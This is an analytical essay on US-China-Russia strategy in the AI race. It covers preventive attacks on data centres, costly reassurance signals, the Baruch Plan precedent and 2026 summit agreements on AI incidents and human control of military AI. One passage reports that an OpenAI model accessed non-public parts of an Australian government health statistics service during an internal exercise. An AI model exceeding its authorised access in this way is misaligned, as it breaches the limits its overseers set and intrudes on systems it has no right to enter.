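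In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This showed that data centres are vulnerable, but Iran was already at war, so the attack is weak evidence that governments would start a war to stop an AI project.

If MAIM worked, Russia and China would have less need for new nuclear weapons, because they could threaten the American AI project directly. But if the RAND critics are right that the threat is not credible, a government that wanted to make it credible might have to buy many more long-range conventional missiles, which would itself be an arms buildup.

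### When a country might attack first

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when the development of AGI might lead one country to attack another. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four factors in the final version of their study for RAND:

- **The expected change in power.** A large, fast and lasting change gives a country more reason to attack than a small or temporary one.
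- **How well an attack would work.** Destroying one data centre does little good if the rival has ten others.
- **What it would cost.** Against a nuclear power, the cost could include the attacker's own cities.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A country that expects war, or extreme demands, from a stronger rival has less to lose by fighting now.

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first country to develop and adopt it. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

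*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and rates the probability of war as low in absolute terms. According to its abstract, a country trying to keep a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. If the United States developed AGI first, Beijing and Moscow would therefore have more reason to fear an American attack than Washington would have to fear theirs.

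Hendrycks and colleagues recall two precedents for considering such an attack. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack happened, which fits the low probability that Burdette and Demelash give.

The idea has returned in discussions of AI. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, called on the American government to study diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options for keeping China from reaching AGI first. Even if the government only studied an attack, Chinese officials who read the report would have good reason to protect their data centres, and perhaps to buy weapons to retaliate with.

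Researchers disagree directly about how to make such attacks less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres to stay vulnerable, so that no country can hope to win a race for dominance. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that an attacker has less to gain. Vulnerable data centres may discourage a country from racing, but they are also easier targets for a frightened rival.

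Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. They recommend that the United States focus on avoiding disaster, whoever leads in AI, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. A rival might struggle to tell those preparations, which could include new weapons, from preparations to attack.

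## Whether the leader can reassure its rivals

If Russia and China were confident that the United States would not use its AI lead against them, they would have much less reason to arm. Reassurance means giving them that confidence through steps that require the United States to give something up or that Russia and China can check for themselves.

### Why promises are not enough

A government that planned to exploit its lead would promise restraint just as readily as one that did not. So if Beijing thought there was an even chance that Washington would exploit its lead, a promise of restraint would not change that estimate.

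Now suppose Washington does something that four in five restrained governments would do, but only one in five exploitative ones. The chance that Washington is exploitative falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

In the first example of when arming makes sense, a country did better to arm if its chance of being exploited was above one third. With these invented numbers, China would arm after a promise but not after the costly step.

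An expensive step is convincing only if it would hurt a government that planned to exploit its advantage more than it would hurt any other. Spending a billion dollars on AI safety research would prove little, because a government that planned to dominate China could afford it too. The military cuts Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988 included six tank divisions in Eastern Europe and units trained to cross rivers under attack. The Soviet army would have badly needed these forces to invade West Germany, but could manage without them if it only meant to defend itself.

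Intentions can also change. Suppose Beijing puts the risk of exploitation at 20 per cent today, but sees a one in four chance that a restrained American government will be replaced by an exploitative one before new Chinese missiles could be ready. The overall risk is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40 per cent, which again makes arming the better choice. American presidents serve four-year terms, and Russia's Sarmat missile has taken 15 years. A limit that a later president could not quickly undo therefore reassures rivals more than proof of what the present one intends.

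### What a costly signal would look like

The United States could let China use its best models to repair Chinese software. That would reduce the head start Project Glasswing gives its members, a head start that worried Chinese analysts. A government that wanted to exploit flaws in Chinese software would also lose more by doing this than a restrained one would, because its spies could no longer use the flaws China had fixed. But the Americans could keep the most useful flaws to themselves, and Chinese developers could train their own models on the answers they received.

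Limits on military uses of AI are hard to check because an officer can switch software on in minutes. Limits on the weapons AI would assist are easier to check. For example, other countries could check a cap on missile interceptors in orbit by tracking the satellites that carried them. Such a cap would help protect the Russian and Chinese deterrents even if American AI improved.

Inspectors could visit data centres and count the chips, but the same chips can train a customer service program or a hacking tool. Engineers might build chips that securely record what they are used for, and inspectors could compare that record with what the owner declared. Both governments would then have to trust the hardware, and companies would have to let foreigners near their trade secrets.

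Small errors in counting chips would matter too. If a country had 5 million AI chips and inspectors could account for them to within 3 per cent, the country could hide up to 150,000, which is 1.5 times as many as xAI had in its 2024 cluster. As training methods improve, a secret project will need fewer chips, so inspectors would have to become more accurate to provide the same assurance.

American companies can also undermine a diplomat's assurances, because Chinese officials can read what the companies say publicly. The historian Niall Ferguson recounts that in May 2026 Anthropic urged policymakers to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

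### The offer of 1946

The United States once offered to give up a much clearer lead. In March 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb, a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. The group did not trust inspection alone, because if countries could run such plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to guess what each was really for. The proposal would let only the authority run them, so any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

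Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out the controls.

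The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse the American version. It would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have had a large say in when the system was working well enough for American disarmament. If the arrangement had collapsed halfway, only the United States would have known how to build a bomb. The United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on punishment.

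The Americans made their offer less convincing that summer. On 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, they exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. A month later Truman signed a law that restricted the sharing of nuclear information even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. At the end of December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

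The Soviet Union might have refused a better offer than the Baruch Plan too, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence that a leader can never reassure a rival, but better evidence that the order of concessions matters. Baruch asked the weaker side to give up its best protection first and trust the stronger side to follow, and Dario Amodei asks much the same of China in his "entente" proposal.

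### From Lima to Washington

Recent American and Chinese agreements on AI have required much less of either side. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that policy in 2022, so it gave up nothing. The statement was not a treaty and provided for no inspections. It also left both countries free to use AI in warning systems or to advise the person who decides.

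Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington visit produced the main agreement on AI, which is seventh on the official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

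*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except in what they call the technology. The White House writes "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for AI in general. A Chinese reader who didn't know this could think Washington was announcing talks about something much more alarming.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not list those subjects. Neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what would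 count as an incident, or what should happen after an alert.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. EconoTimes reports that in June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack, and a quick call could explain that it was an accident. Beijing would have more reason to believe the caller if the company also shared its records of what the model did.

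But the channel deals with accidents, while a reverse Sputnik would come mainly from fear of what the United States might do on purpose. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

### What came of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second wording would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small engagement. Even under the first, an officer could approve a long list of targets that he had barely read.

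Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and make sure that it always stays under human control. His statement is broader than Bessent's account and compatible with it, but it describes what the countries should do, not what they had agreed to do.

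| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular talks** (September) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet again by November | An "AI Dialogue", to meet again in November |
| **Incidents** (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI incidents |
| **Content of the talks** (November) | Testing before release, and human judgment in command | Risks and benefits in general |
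| **Military use** (November) | A human involved in any decision, or in major actions | Xi calls for AI to stay under human control |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum safety rules, without describing them. It is a weak source for such an important claim. On the same day, Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

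These understandings are political commitments, not treaties, and either leader could drop them. The announcements mention no inspections or penalties. The commitments also require little sacrifice, since neither government has said that it will give up a weapon, a model or a chip because of them.

American actions that week were less reassuring. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent told CNBC that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Because the controls cost American companies sales, they are a more believable signal than anything said in Shenzhen that Washington means to stay ahead. They do not prove that it means to attack, but a frightened government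 would notice them more than a promise about human control.

### Russia's separate conversation

Russia is not part of the AI dialogue or the incident channel, which are both between the United States and China. But Vladimir Putin did meet Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, in the first three-way meeting of its kind. The leaders discussed nuclear arms and the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and ended by calling for fewer nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Officials had played down hopes of a major deal. AI may also have come up, since *APEC Summit LIVE* (Mithun MK and Fathima Zahra H, 2026) lists it among the subjects of the meeting.

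Nuclear talks probably matter more to Moscow than an AI channel would, because it worries most about American missile defences. An American offer to limit Golden Dome would address that worry directly. But leaving Russia out of the AI talks has drawbacks. Russia has made no promise like the one in Lima, and it would have no agreed way to ask about an American AI system that had broken into its networks.

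### Restrained advantage

*Before parity*, the China Books Review essay, came out the month before the May summit and proposes a policy of "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation". The United States would neither rush to exploit its lead in AI, which the essay expects to be temporary, nor cooperate too early with a government that has a long record of hacking. It would start with a few principles:

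- Both countries would refrain from targeting civilian infrastructure.
- When a new model was far more capable than existing ones, there would be a pause for defenders to catch up.
- China would accept the same restraint if one of its models pulled ahead.
- Closer cooperation would depend on measurable changes in how China behaves in cyberspace.
- Both countries would keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals, partly through safeguards built into hardware.

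The pause is the most promising of these as a signal. It would cost an American company months of sales, and outsiders could see whether it had released the model. But the pause would reassure China only if Chinese defenders also learned about the flaws during that time.

The essay therefore suggests that, in return for Chinese restraint, the United States could let selected Chinese companies test their software with Mythos. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, with a cap on how much the companies could use the model. That would limit copying of the model, but the companies would have to show their code to an American firm, whose staff would see the flaws first. China's minister of state security has named Mythos as a threat, so he would be unlikely to agree. A simpler offer would be to tell Chinese companies about flaws in widely used open-source software at the same time as members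 of Project Glasswing are told.

The condition about Chinese hacking would be hard to apply. A fall in detected attacks could mean China was attacking less or its hackers had become better at hiding. American officials could always find grounds to say China had not yet earned the next step, much as Washington could have delayed its own disarmament under the Baruch Plan.

### Niall Ferguson's détente

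Ferguson wants the two governments to move much faster and aim for an arms control agreement that covers AI. He proposes that they use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading to other countries, as the nuclear powers did with the bomb from the late 1960s. The leading companies would also make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

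He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when the United States alone had the bomb, and thinks Beijing's insecurity is rational. He worries less about a slow Chinese arms build-up than about a sudden move to control the Taiwan Strait and the island's chip factories. China might not need to invade. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight over it. China would make such a move to avoid falling further behind, so he thinks the United States should reassure it soon. He adds that Washington can't easily afford an arms race, because it has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024.

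Ferguson's analogy with the American atomic monopoly poses some difficulty for his argument. He praises the Truman administration's restraint in that period and sees much less of it in Washington today. But Stalin rejected Truman's offer and built a bomb anyway. If Truman's restraint did not reassure Moscow, a less restrained government will find it harder to reassure Beijing.

The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation also gives China a reason to delay signing an AI agreement. The 1968 treaty recognised as nuclear powers only countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967, which included China. If an AI agreement divided countries in the same way, Beijing would want a model as good as Mythos first. The United States could avoid this by accepting China as an equal member from the start, but that would mean agreeing to let China catch up.

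### Does China have to catch up first?

The two proposals differ on whether China's weakness should delay talks. *Before parity* predicts no credible conversation about controlling AI until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Ferguson accepts that the Soviet Union waited to negotiate until it had caught up, but thinks China should talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack.

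An older agreement supports Ferguson. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. In return, they promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japan had a much smaller economy than the United States and would probably have fallen further behind in an unlimited race. The battleship limits lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice that it would leave. A weaker country can therefore accept a lower limit if the stronger one gives up something that matters and both can check the result. Checking would be harder for AI, which can't be counted as easily as battleships.

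Rivals can be even less equal and still make agreements that help both sides avoid an accident. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, when the Soviet Union was still far behind in long-range missiles. The Lima statement and the new incident channel are agreements of this kind.

In 2026 the United States, which was ahead, has been at least as reluctant to cooperate as China. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was unwilling to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi has asked for more coordination. He gives up little by asking, because a brake on AI would slow the leader most, just as Gromyko's proposal in 1946 would have destroyed only American bombs. Still, his requests show that Beijing is willing to talk before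 it catches up.

The claim that talks must wait is therefore too broad. It is most convincing when applied to an agreement that caps the abilities of the best models, because such a cap would preserve the American lead and nobody yet knows how to verify it. Waiting is also risky. The Soviet Union agreed to limit its intercontinental missiles only after it had spent a decade building them.
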